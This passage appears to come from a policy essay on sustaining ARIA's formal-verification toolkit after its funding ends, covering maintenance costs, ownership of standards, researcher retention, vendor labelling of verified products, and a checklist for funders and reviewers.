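At the Commons hearing, Clifford said that if nobody else wants to take on a programme's work after three to five years and it still depends on ARIA, "then that is a failure". Clifford learned this rule as a venture capitalist. It is sensible for start-ups but suits shared tools less well, because a tool can be valuable to thousands of people without any of them having a reason to pay for it. Gur was more flexible and told MPs that a second or even a third programme might follow the first. Ammann still lists the maintenance, documentation, standards and governance of the toolkit among the programme's open questions.

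Maintenance is the cheapest of these problems to solve. Suppose the toolkit needs two engineers at £150,000 a year each, including overheads, and £50,000 a year for servers and security checks. Five years would cost £1.75m, about 3% of the programme's budget. ARIA could set that sum aside in 2027 and give it to whichever organisation takes over the code.

Standards also need an owner. If two groups change the modelling language in different ways, a certificate that one group's checker accepts may fail in the other's. The owner should publish a fixed definition for each version and a set of example proofs, specifying which ones every checker must accept and which it must reject. Regulators could then rely on a certificate without having to trust one particular checker.

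Researchers will leave for work unrelated to guarantees unless they find jobs in the field soon after their contracts end. A small amount of money at that point can have a large effect. Suppose the hypothetical fund above spent another £100,000 on short extensions, which persuaded two of the three leavers to stay. The fund would then have made seven lasting additions for £1.1m, or £157,000 each instead of £200,000. The extensions might also cost less than recruiting and training two new people.

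Hospitals, water companies and other adopters will want to know whom to call when a verified component fails. Ammann expects companies to provide some of this support, but sees a danger that selling a system could weaken the assurance that made it valuable. A vendor might add a feature the proof does not cover and still advertise the product as verified. To prevent this, every release could carry a label giving the exact version, the properties the proof covers and the date the checker last accepted the proof. ARIA could require these labels in its licences or contracts while it still has some influence over the teams.

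### A checklist for funders and reviewers

- Before the first grant, record how many people work on the problem, what verification costs and what likely users believe.
- Find the assumption that would ruin the programme if it were false, and ask who has tested it. Chu warns that researchers tend to work on the parts that are sure to succeed.
- Judge results against the programme's original aims as well as its current ones.
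- Keep in touch with applicants who narrowly missed out, and compare them with the winners.
- Count users only if the programme does not pay them.
- Test training tasks for their effect on dangerous abilities before releasing them.
- Pay for an outside evaluation, and publish it even if it is unflattering.
- A year before the money ends, name the person or organisation responsible for each tool and standard.
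- Return two years after the end to see what people still use.
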